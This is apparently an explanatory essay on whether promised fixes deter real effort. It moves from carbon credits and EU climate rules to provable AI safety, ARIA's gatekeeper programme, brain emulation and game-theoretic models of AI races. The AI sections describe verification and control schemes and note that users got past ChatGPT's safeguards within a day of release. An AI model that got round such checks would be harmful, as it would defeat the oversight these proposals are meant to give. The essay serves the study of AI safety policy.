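This argument works only if credits compete with emissions cuts for money. Companies can also count credits against their emissions instead of cutting them, and this is easier when credits are cheap. The airline easyJet's spending on credits equalled only 2.7 percent of its investment, yet the credits covered 78 percent of its emissions. It is more reassuring that most companies offset very little. Among oil and gas companies, Eni offset the largest share of its total emissions, at 1.4 percent, counting those from the fuel it sells.

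Stolz and Probst did find competition for money at two airlines. In 2020 Delta Air Lines promised to spend $1 billion over ten years on climate measures, including both carbon credits and cuts to its own emissions. Three years later it had spent $284 million on credits. Spread evenly, the budget would have provided $300 million by then, leaving $16 million for everything else. Delta later said it would need more money, so the budget was less fixed than it had seemed. easyJet stopped its large-scale offsetting in 2022 and said it would put the money into cutting emissions from its own operations.

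The conflict at Shell, Eni and Inpex was in their emissions targets, which all three companies allowed themselves to meet partly with credits. Eni has said how many credits it expects to use, but it is unclear how many Shell and Inpex will use.

### What a change in ratings revealed

Kim, Li and Wu (2026), in *Carbon Offsets*, used a change in company ratings to reduce the selection problem. At the end of 2018 Sustainalytics, which rates companies on environmental and social performance, changed its method, and the average company moved by 20 percentiles in its industry's ranking. Companies that fell lost some of their large investors and so had a new reason to look greener, although they had done nothing to cause the fall. Kim and colleagues compared what these companies did next with what other companies did.

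Downgraded companies tended to cut their own emissions when doing so was cheap. When it was expensive, the average downgraded company bought additional offsets equal to 41 to 57 percent of its direct emissions in 2018. Companies whose boards did not oversee environmental matters also bought more offsets after a downgrade, but became no more likely to choose high-quality ones.

Price probably explains much of this. Kim and colleagues calculate that companies pay on average forty times as much to cut a tonne of their own emissions as to buy an offset, and 70 percent of the offsets that listed companies used cost less than $4. Companies that relied on cheap, low-quality offsets also regained their ratings and investors much as companies that cut their emissions did.

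After a downgrade, fossil fuel and industrial companies cut their direct emissions and became more likely to choose good offsets, perhaps because regulators and the public watch them closely. They did not buy more offsets. Consumer and service companies, whose customers can't easily judge an offset, bought more without improving quality.

This is the best evidence that some companies under pressure choose offsets over emissions cuts, but it does not show that companies cut less because they could buy offsets. The change in ratings altered the pressure on companies, and all of them could buy offsets both before and after it. Without offsets, a company facing very expensive cuts might have made them anyway, or accepted the lower rating and done nothing.

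Whether carbon credits replace emissions cuts depends on how companies set their climate targets, according to Lauer and colleagues. If a company would have adopted the same target without credits, every credit it uses replaces a cut. Credits also replace cuts when a company has a fixed climate budget, because money spent on credits can't be spent on cuts. But some companies may set a target only because credits make it affordable. For them, the cost of credits is a small incentive to cut emissions they would otherwise have ignored.

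Other companies may set a higher target because they can use credits. Suppose a company would have promised to cut emissions by 90 percent without credits, but promises 100 percent with them. If it still cuts 90 percent and offsets the rest, the credits have not reduced its own cuts. If it cuts 70 percent and offsets 30, its own cuts are 20 percentage points smaller, yet it reports a 100 percent reduction instead of 90.

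### European rules on removals and credits

The EU's 2021 climate law requires a net cut of at least 55 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Removals may contribute no more than 225 million tonnes towards this target, so emissions themselves must fall by nearly 53 percent. A separate rule sets member states a target of 310 million tonnes of net removals from land and forests by the same year. If they meet it, the extra 85 million tonnes will make the net cut larger, but they cannot replace the emissions cuts needed to meet the 55 percent target.

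The EU's limit shows that lawmakers can anticipate deterrence and restrict it. Below the ceiling, however, countries can still count some land removals against transport emissions instead of cutting them. The limit also offers no protection if forests absorb less than expected, in which case emissions have to fall further or the EU misses its target.

The 2040 target leaves more room for international credits. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a net cut of 90 percent, with credits supplying up to 3 percentage points from 2036. By December, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament had raised the limit on credits to 5 points and kept the 90 percent target. This lowered the minimum cut within Europe from 87 to 85 percent, and European removals can supply part of that.

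This looks like a public example of deterrence, since credits rose and domestic effort fell by the same amount. But without credits, the reluctant governments might have demanded a lower overall target, such as 85 percent, and Europe would then have made the same cuts at home and paid for none abroad. Politicians, like the companies that Lauer and colleagues describe, may accept a more ambitious target only because it includes an easier way to meet it.

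Credits are more dangerous when they count towards a legal obligation. Stolz and Probst note that carbon taxes in Colombia and South Africa, and emissions trading in California and South Korea, let companies meet part of their obligations with credits. Without credits, a company would have to cut emissions, pay the tax or buy a permit, so a cheap credit directly weakens its reason to cut.

In *Carbon credits are failing to help with climate change*, Macintosh, Trencher and colleagues (2025) call offsets one of the most pernicious obstacles to phasing out fossil fuels. Probst co-wrote this commentary in the same year as the study that found offsetting negligible. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the study examined companies' voluntary purchases, whereas a main recommendation of the commentary, according to PIK's *How offsets are hampering decarbonisation and undermining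 carbon markets*, is to remove offsets from national carbon markets.

### Governments and solar geoengineering

Carbon removal is more useful than solar geoengineering to a government that wants to cut emissions less, because removal counts towards a net zero target and reflecting sunlight does not. Researchers can therefore look for reliance on removal in official plans, but reliance on future solar geoengineering might show up only in private advice or in a general lack of urgency.

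Official positions on solar geoengineering are also still forming. In *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection on how states and industries see geoengineering, Lazard (2026) describes their interests and strategies as undeveloped but changing fast. The contributors had to infer many positions from public information and do not present them as definitive. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither.

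The record of past decisions is therefore a poor guide to whether solar geoengineering will deter mitigation. A government that weakened a target because it expected cooling would have good reasons not to say so, since the technology is so controversial. That could change quickly if a deployment began and seemed to work.

### Separate targets and clearer promises

Officials now often acknowledge the risk of deterrence, but this may not change what they do. In their study of Swiss policy, one of the 2024 cases, von Rothkirch and colleagues found that people involved in the policy disagreed about which emissions are residual but hardly discussed the disagreement. Many answered worries about deterrence by saying the world needs all the options.

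*Beyond ‘doing both’* criticises such phrases because they don't specify how much of each option the speaker has in mind. Even the insurer Axa's statement that emissions cuts come "first and foremost" gives no amount or date. The paper prefers statements like the Club of Rome's that keeping to 1.5°C means ending the use of coal without carbon capture by 2050 and reducing oil and gas by 60 to 90 percent. Readers can check a government's plans against a statement like that.

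Separate targets for emissions and removals would make the law equally precise. The paper adds that governments should reserve residual emissions for essential activities rather than let whoever can afford credits decide which emissions continue.

A similar remedy for companies is to stop treating credits as offsets. 10 New Insights in Climate Science's *carbon credit markets integrity challenges and emergent responses* describes proposals for companies to present credits as "contributions" to climate action elsewhere, which they could not subtract from their own emissions. A company could then no longer use a $4 credit to avoid an emissions cut that costs $160. It might also stop buying credits, since many companies buy them to improve their emissions figures. In one survey that Lauer and colleagues cite, 155 of 186 buyers said they used credits to meet voluntary targets at low cost.

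### Would the delay have happened anyway?

Defenders of these technologies can reply that delay came first and prompted Crutzen to call for research on solar geoengineering. McLaren and Markusson's history of technological promises can support this reply as easily as their own argument. If nuclear power, efficiency and carbon capture each served in turn as a reason to wait, politicians might simply have found another reason if carbon removal had not been available.

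Oil companies would have had profits to protect and Danish farmers would have resisted limits on livestock in any case. Markusson and colleagues partly accept this. They describe dependence on fossil fuels as a condition that makes deterrence more likely, and they call for research on how much deterrence matters compared with other causes of delay.

The reply, however, depends on one excuse being as good as another. A company that has promised net zero can't openly plan to emit as much as before unless it also plans to pay for removals. The promise of removal is therefore most useful as an excuse where law or public pressure has already ruled out simpler ones. That includes much of the world economy, now that most national emissions fall under a net zero pledge. But some of those governments and companies might never have made the pledge if it had required them to eliminate all their emissions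 without removals.

Better evidence could come from companies that stop using offsets. When easyJet gave up large-scale offsetting, it said it would redirect the money to its own operations, which comes close to showing directly what a company does without offsets. Researchers could check whether its emissions then fell faster than those of similar airlines. But companies have grown wary of offsets largely because journalists and campaigners accused them of greenwashing, and those accusations also put pressure on them to cut emissions. A faster fall after 2022 could therefore have come from that pressure rather than from the loss of offsets.

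## What provable safety and brain emulation promise for AI

Net zero plans count on carbon removal at a scale nobody has yet achieved. Researchers who worry about very powerful AI have also proposed ambitious technical fixes. One is to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within set limits. Another is whole brain emulation, copying a human brain into software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For AI, the counterpart of mitigation is caution, such as testing models thoroughly, holding back those that fail and building more powerful ones more slowly.

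By late 2026, AI could write proofs about ordinary software quickly and cheaply, but nobody had proved that a general-purpose AI system would do no harm. Brain emulation is much further off, since researchers have not fully emulated even a worm.

### The three parts of a safety guarantee

Developers judge AI systems mainly by testing them, and tests can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, recount this example and argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to provide a quantitative guarantee. It would have three parts:

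- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world as modelled, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

Suppose an AI system controls how much chlorine goes into a city's water. The specification could set a maximum concentration at every tap. The world model would describe how water moves through the pipes and how quickly chlorine breaks down. The verifier would check that no command the AI could give would push the concentration above the maximum, and this check wouldn't require anyone to understand how the AI chose its commands.

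The guarantee depends on how well the model describes the world. If the model leaves out burst pipes, the proof does not cover what happens when one bursts. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 100 steps gives at least 90 percent confidence that the system will stay safe. Over 1,000 steps, the minimum falls to 37 percent. The true chance of safety may be higher, because an error in the model need not cause harm.

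### Proof as the "only path"

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called proof "the only path which guarantees safe controlled AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. They reasoned that even a superintelligent system cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible, and that cheap, simple hardware can check a very long proof.

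They propose that powerful software should carry a proof that it meets its specification, and that computer chips should be unable to run it without one. Other equipment would work the same way. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and spread a virus, the design software would produce only designs it could prove safe for humans, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without proofs.

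Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of this software to be ordinary code with proofs attached. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them in this form, because the inner workings of neural networks, the technology behind today's leading AI models, are too messy to verify. People would still decide what the specification should require, with help from AI.

Their argument supports a narrower claim than "only path". Proof may be the only way to get mathematical certainty, but people accept many technologies without certainty. The plan also depends on every maker of powerful chips adopting the same checks.

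Others doubt that such a proof is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who objects that a proof based on current physics might lose relevance when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate within known limits, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. This seems a good answer to his objection, but it does not make a proof about an entire AI system and its surroundings easier to produce.

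### Proofs about software have become much cheaper

Formal verification means proving that a program has a certain property. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs someone tried, a proof covers every input of a stated kind. Until recently, such proofs took experts years and were impractical for most software.

AI is well suited to writing proofs because its mistakes are easy to catch. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that a small verified program checks each proof and rejects any that is invalid, so the AI has to try again. He predicted that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream. Less than a year later, Keles (2026) wrote in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it had.

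*Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how the company's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude worked largely alone for 11 days, and the proof ran to 13 million lines. Mathematicians had been working on their own version since 2024.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

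The guarantees are narrower than the number of libraries may suggest. They cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each program will finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing its built-in checks on any input under 64 megabytes, provided the computer behaves like the proof's mathematical model of a processor and operating system.

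### Why proving code correct is easier than proving AI harmless

Software with such a guarantee can still do damage. For example, an email program that never crashes will deliver fraudulent messages. To rule out fraud, its developers would have to define fraud mathematically and model what the recipient knows and believes.

| Claim to prove | What the specification must define | What the model must cover |
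|---|---|---|
| A program never crashes | A crash | The processor and operating system |
| Tap water never contains too much chlorine | A maximum concentration | Pipes, pumps and chemistry |
| A chatbot never gives harmful advice | Harm, and what it means to cause it | The user's circumstances and much of the outside world |

Making proofs easier to produce helps most with the first claim. For the others, much of the work is writing the specification and the model. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, report in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that this is already the bottleneck for ordinary software. Hillel Wayne, who teaches the widely used verification method TLA+, similarly points out in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that nobody can verify a property without first stating it, and that some properties can't be expressed in TLA+.

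Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether some outcomes count as harm. A specification could instead forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but researchers have no reliable way to read an AI's beliefs. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a new molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

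Human behaviour is another obstacle, since a model that predicted it accurately would probably be too complicated for anyone to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the AI is safe whichever they choose. But a wider range makes it harder to prove anything useful.

They also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that if an AI can plan well enough to threaten humanity, accurate models of the world must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside the AI, in a form nobody could check.

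### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put these ideas into practice since 2024, at first with Dalrymple as programme director. It planned to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, for example in running power grids. It hoped the demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", which would verify that the AI was safe to use.

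ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

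In *Safeguarded AI*, the new director, Ammann (2026), also attributes the change to a lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. An earlier American project showed that verified software could withstand determined attacks, even on a crewed helicopter, but the proofs took too much work to extend to larger systems.

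ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* invited teams to apply for £20 million to prove that important software is secure, working in eight-week sprints so that they could set more ambitious goals as AI improved. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the agency is now funding eight projects with £22 million of the programme's £59 million budget. The projects include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android phones.

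The programme ends in late 2027. If it succeeds, it will make important systems harder to attack, which is useful whether or not the attacker uses AI. But it will no longer test the original hope that governments would require powerful AI to pass through a gatekeeper.

### How emulation could make AI safer

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008. Some people interested in AI safety, including Dalrymple, have since taken up the idea. They hope that an emulated person would keep human values, which engineers find hard to build into an AI from scratch. The online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is about Dalrymple's plan.

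*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a sceptical essay by the LessWrong writer djbinder, describes three ways emulation might help make AI safe. Developers could copy trusted people and run the copies to help oversee AI during a dangerous period. They could gradually make an emulated person more intelligent, in the hope that the resulting superintelligence would still care about people. Or they could study an emulation as a working example of human values and use what they learned to train other AI systems.

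### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To scan a brain, researchers preserve it, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under electron microscopes. Newer methods swell the tissue with a polymer so that cheaper light microscopes can resolve the connections between neurons. Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome. The process destroys the brain, so a volunteer could be scanned only after death.

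Next, researchers model how each neuron responds to signals from others. They need recordings from living brains, as well as a wiring diagram, to set the values in their equations. The best recordings from the worm *C. elegans* cover only about half of its roughly 300 neurons, for a few minutes, while the animal is held still. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

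Learning is harder still to model. Connections between neurons change over hours and days, but the methods that show them in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers cannot look at the same connection twice. Most models leave these changes out. According to djbinder, a human emulation built this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories.

Finally, a computer has to run the model. The table draws on djbinder's essay and on Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

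| Animal | Neurons | Complete wiring diagram | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Since 1986 | Basic movement, without learning |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Since 2024 | Feeding and grooming, with most of the brain switched off |
| Mouse | 70 million | No | Parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons involved in vision |
| Human | 86 billion | No | All neurons in simplified form, with guessed wiring |

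The human simulation, at Fudan University in China, used 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of normal speed. Its creators estimated the wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual connections. The simulation shows that computers can handle models of this size, but it did not reproduce any person's mind.

### Costs and dates

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. Mapping each neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm diagram, but about $100 in recent projects on small animals. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost at least $7 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost around $100 million, mainly because software can do most of the proofreading.

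A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a price of $1 per neuron for about 2030. Even at that price, a wiring diagram of a human brain would cost about $86 billion. Schons's estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a complete human emulation by the late 2040s therefore depends on prices continuing to fall.

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or young zebrafish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives the same time range. A mouse might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion. These dates are optimistic, and Schons warns that a human emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take another 20 to 50 years.

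The first human emulation would also probably combine data from many brains, so developers could not use it to make copies of someone they already trusted.

### Replacement for caution, or addition to it?

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing weaker technical methods with proof. They call alignment, which tries to make AI behave as people want, "valuable" but "inadequate for human safety". Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the main alternatives inadequate, but add that "solving the technical problems is not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented".

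Neither group proposes proof as a replacement for caution. A strict proof requirement would stop developers from running a powerful AI system until they could show it was safe, whereas carbon removal lets a coal plant keep running. The original proposals are therefore closer to a strict emissions limit than to a climate fix. They become more like a fix if a developer builds or releases such a system now because a proof may be available later.

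Ammann presents ARIA's current work as an addition to other safety efforts. Ammann writes that how much AI can help with proofs "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". The programme therefore needs at least partial success from the alignment research that Tegmark and Omohundro thought inadequate.

Some supporters of emulation see it as an alternative route to superintelligence. As djbinder points out, this would work only if everyone stopped improving ordinary AI in the meantime, which would probably take a global moratorium. That would require far more caution than developers show today. Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the dangers of AI, hoping that models based on human brains would share human values, but is now "less certain about this assumption" because AI is advancing so quickly. Schons now supports emulation mainly for its value to neuroscience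 and medicine.

### The charge that this work is a distraction

The first objection to emulation as a safety measure is that it may come too late. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, djbinder expects AGI to arrive first, probably within five to ten years. Even with AGI's help, a human emulation would take at least six months to build and probably more than a year, because laboratory neurons need time to mature and researchers would have to test the method on mice.

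The copy would then cost about $40,000 an hour to run. Even if it thought five times as fast as a person, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. It might also be untrustworthy. Drugs and small genetic differences can alter personality, so slight errors in the model could produce someone who is "effectively drunk or insane".

The essay also estimates what an extra $100 million for emulation would achieve before AGI. It gives a 1 percent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and that the world would agree to a moratorium while researchers built them. In that case, the money would add about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of finishing before the moratorium collapsed, and finishing in time would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these figures gives a risk reduction of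 three in a million. All three are guesses, and tripling each would make the result 27 times larger. A reader who agreed with djbinder called emulation "a bad investment of time or money".

The criticism of formal verification is milder and often comes from people who practise it. Wayne is enthusiastic about the method but calls the idea that it will solve the problems of AI-written software once and for all "nonsense". Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate this criticism, because they want researchers to start with easier problems that are worth solving anyway. For example, proving that nobody can enter a computer without a valid password would make it harder to steal a powerful AI model, even if no one ever managed to specify "don't drive humanity extinct".

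*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research could also make matters worse. It argues that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but that solving only some of the problems would be "quite bad", because developers could use the partial results to build more capable AI. In a reply, one commenter mostly agrees but makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, and considers some of that work among the most promising research for AI safety.

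## Which climate findings carry over to AI

No known experiment tests whether the promise of provable safety or brain emulation makes people less willing to regulate AI, or makes developers less careful. The closest evidence comes from surveys about other messages on AI and from mathematical models of competition between developers. The climate findings carry over only in part, because proof sounds more reassuring than aerosol injection, a few laboratories make many of the decisions about AI, and AI has no rule like net zero that would let developers substitute a future proof for testing today.

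### Surveys about AI

People who study the present harms of AI, such as bias and misinformation, often complain that talk of human extinction distracts from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

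The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

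*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this result doesn't show how institutions set their agendas and spend their money. Carton and colleagues made much the same objection to opinion surveys on carbon removal. The headlines were also alarming, so the result may not apply to a promise of provable safety, which would be reassuring.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a closer test, an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI can save energy, and others that it uses a lot. On a 200-point scale, the message about saving energy raised people's belief that AI would help the environment by 20.5 points. It lowered support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 4.2 points, from an average of about 42, where zero is neutral.

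The paper's abstract reports this as lower support for regulation, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests (one-sided p = 0.069, or about 0.14 in a two-sided test). When the good news came from a news outlet, support fell 6.0 points and the evidence was somewhat stronger (one-sided p = 0.034). Reassurance about one harm may therefore slightly weaken support for regulating it. But energy use is a familiar problem, and people may respond differently to reassurance about losing control of AI.

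*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely American voters, found that 57 percent preferred banning a local data centre to having one with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative came with safety requirements. This looks like a large crowding-out effect, but the requirements were legal, so voters were moving from one kind of regulation to another. A technical promise might not have moved them at all.

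In the same poll, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If a company claimed to have demonstrated this and voters believed it, many could drop their objection without becoming any less cautious. Whether they were right to do so would depend on what the company had actually shown.

Many people might not believe such an announcement. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 percent of respondents said the rules that AI companies propose for their own industry mainly benefit the companies, and only 9 percent said they mainly protect the public. People were similarly suspicious of carbon removal when a fossil fuel company endorsed it. They might be more likely to believe a government agency or a university.

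People who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want it regulated, according to a seven-country survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This correlation does not establish that a reassuring message would lower support for regulation by making AI seem less risky. Researchers made the same kind of inference about carbon removal and the perceived threat of climate change in 2017, and mostly failed to confirm it five years later.

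### A race to build AI first

Public opinion is weak evidence of how competing developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

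A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its care *s* by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, the range of skill among teams. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds to the risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

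*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

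More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely here. More surprisingly, information about rivals' progress does too. A team may cut corners to catch up if it knows it is behind, or to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close.

The model contains no technical fix, but one is simple to add. If the fix reduces the speed a team loses by being careful, teams in the model take more care. For example, if better proof tools halve that loss, cutting corners gains a team half as much, and the formula's level of care doubles. With five teams, maximum enmity and no information about skill, care rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 60 percent.

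### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

A fix can have the opposite effect if it makes the most dangerous option somewhat safer. The preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states developing a technology such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or, once it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that waits may learn how to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may deploy it first.

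In one of the paper's examples, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states deploy it immediately. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind may hold off. Above about 20 percent, both may hold off at first, then deploy only the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up.

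The table gives the chance that the race ends in disaster, calculated from the model's rules and this example's values. The calculation assumes that the states settle on the safest pattern of behaviour that neither would gain by abandoning.

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | What the states do at first | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait | 4% |
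| 15% | Both deploy | 16% |
| 6% | Both deploy | 6% |

Safety research that lowers the risk of the powerful version from 25 to 15 percent therefore makes a disaster about four times as likely. Further research helps, because the states are now deploying the technology anyway and the research makes each deployment safer. But even when the risk falls to 6 percent, the race is more dangerous than it was when both sides were afraid enough of the technology to wait.

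According to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, this result holds only when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies. If enmity is so high that they already are, making those technologies safer reduces the risk. A small safety improvement is most likely to backfire when rivals are holding back and it is just large enough to make them deploy.

Stafford and colleagues call this effect risk compensation rather than moral hazard, because no one shifts the harm onto others. The states in their model suffer the full harm of a disaster and know its exact odds, yet safety research can still leave them worse off.

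A promise of future safety affects developers' incentives differently from an actual improvement. The final stage of Stafford and colleagues' model is a fully safe version of the technology. They find largely similar results without this stage, but acknowledge that the prospect of it strengthens the incentive to wait. A developer who expects a proof of safety in two years might therefore hold back a dangerous system until then, while one who hears "provable safety" and concludes that today's systems are already safer might release it now.

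Carbon removal can in principle take back a tonne emitted decades earlier, but a safety proof completed after an AI system's release cannot undo the damage from that system. Releasing a system now and proving it safe later is therefore a worse plan than emitting carbon now and removing it later, although a company under pressure might still release first.

### Whether rivals would stop together

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said such a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and models two firms that each decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology.

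In the model, a firm weighs the growth in its profits against the risk of a disaster that would end all profits. Suppose another year of development would raise its future profits by 8 percent. If the year carries a 5 percent chance of disaster, the firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. If the chance is 10 percent, it prefers to stop only if its rival also stops. A promise of provable safety could therefore do harm by persuading firms that a true risk of 10 percent was only 5 percent.

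The same research could help firms to stop. If each firm can immediately see whether the other has stopped and trusts it to act rationally, both stop before the danger goes far beyond what they would accept. When trust is low and each is slow to learn whether the other has stopped, they keep racing until disaster strikes. Chips that run only approved software, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, might let rivals check on each other. But Fudenberg and Koh warn that faster detection can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

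In several climate games, fear of a dangerous fix led players to contribute more to mitigation. Fear may do less to restrain AI developers. In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be, because they lose so much by coming second. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager similarly find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

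These models are useful for tracing incentives, but they contain no data on real laboratories. The thresholds of 17 and 20 percent, for instance, depend on values that Stafford and colleagues chose for illustration.

### Six differences between the climate and AI

Whether a climate finding applies to AI depends on the conditions that produced it. The table compares six of them.

| Condition | Likely effect in the case of AI | Strength of the climate evidence |
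|---|---|---|
| How frightening the fix sounds | Proof is more likely than aerosols to make people complacent; emulation could go either way | Moderate |
| Who decides | Surveys of the public are a weaker guide | Weak on decision-makers |
| Who pays for caution | The public has less reason to want an excuse, and developers have more | Moderate for companies, mixed for the public |
| Whether a future fix can count as present effort | Less deterrence, unless new rules allow it | Strong that such rules exist, weak on how much mitigation they displaced |
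| Whether projects share money and staff | Some competition within AI safety | Weak |
| How soon failure would show | Failure shows quickly for proofs about software, perhaps too late for a whole AI system | Strong on slow delivery, weak on whether plans adjust |

Reading about aerosol injection alarmed many people, which may explain why so few became less concerned about climate change. A mathematical proof is not alarming, so it is closer to the optimistic text about geoengineering or the green energy nudge, both of which lowered support for climate policy. Several experiments agree on the nudge, but the evidence on optimistic texts is mixed. The word "proof" also makes it easy to assume too much, for instance that nobody can misuse proven software.

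The climate findings are harder to apply to brain emulation because nobody seems to have asked people how they feel about it. Some may find a digital copy of a trustworthy person comforting, while others may find it as disturbing as dimming the sun.

Voters have some influence over a carbon tax, but they don't decide when a laboratory releases an AI model. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in five countries ranked AI low among important problems, and argues that elites and institutions mainly determine policy on issues the public pays little attention to. Public attention may be growing, since 74 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute poll expected AI to become a more important political issue. For now, the reassuring surveys of climate opinion cover the public, who have the least control over AI, and the climate evidence on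 decision-makers is much more limited.

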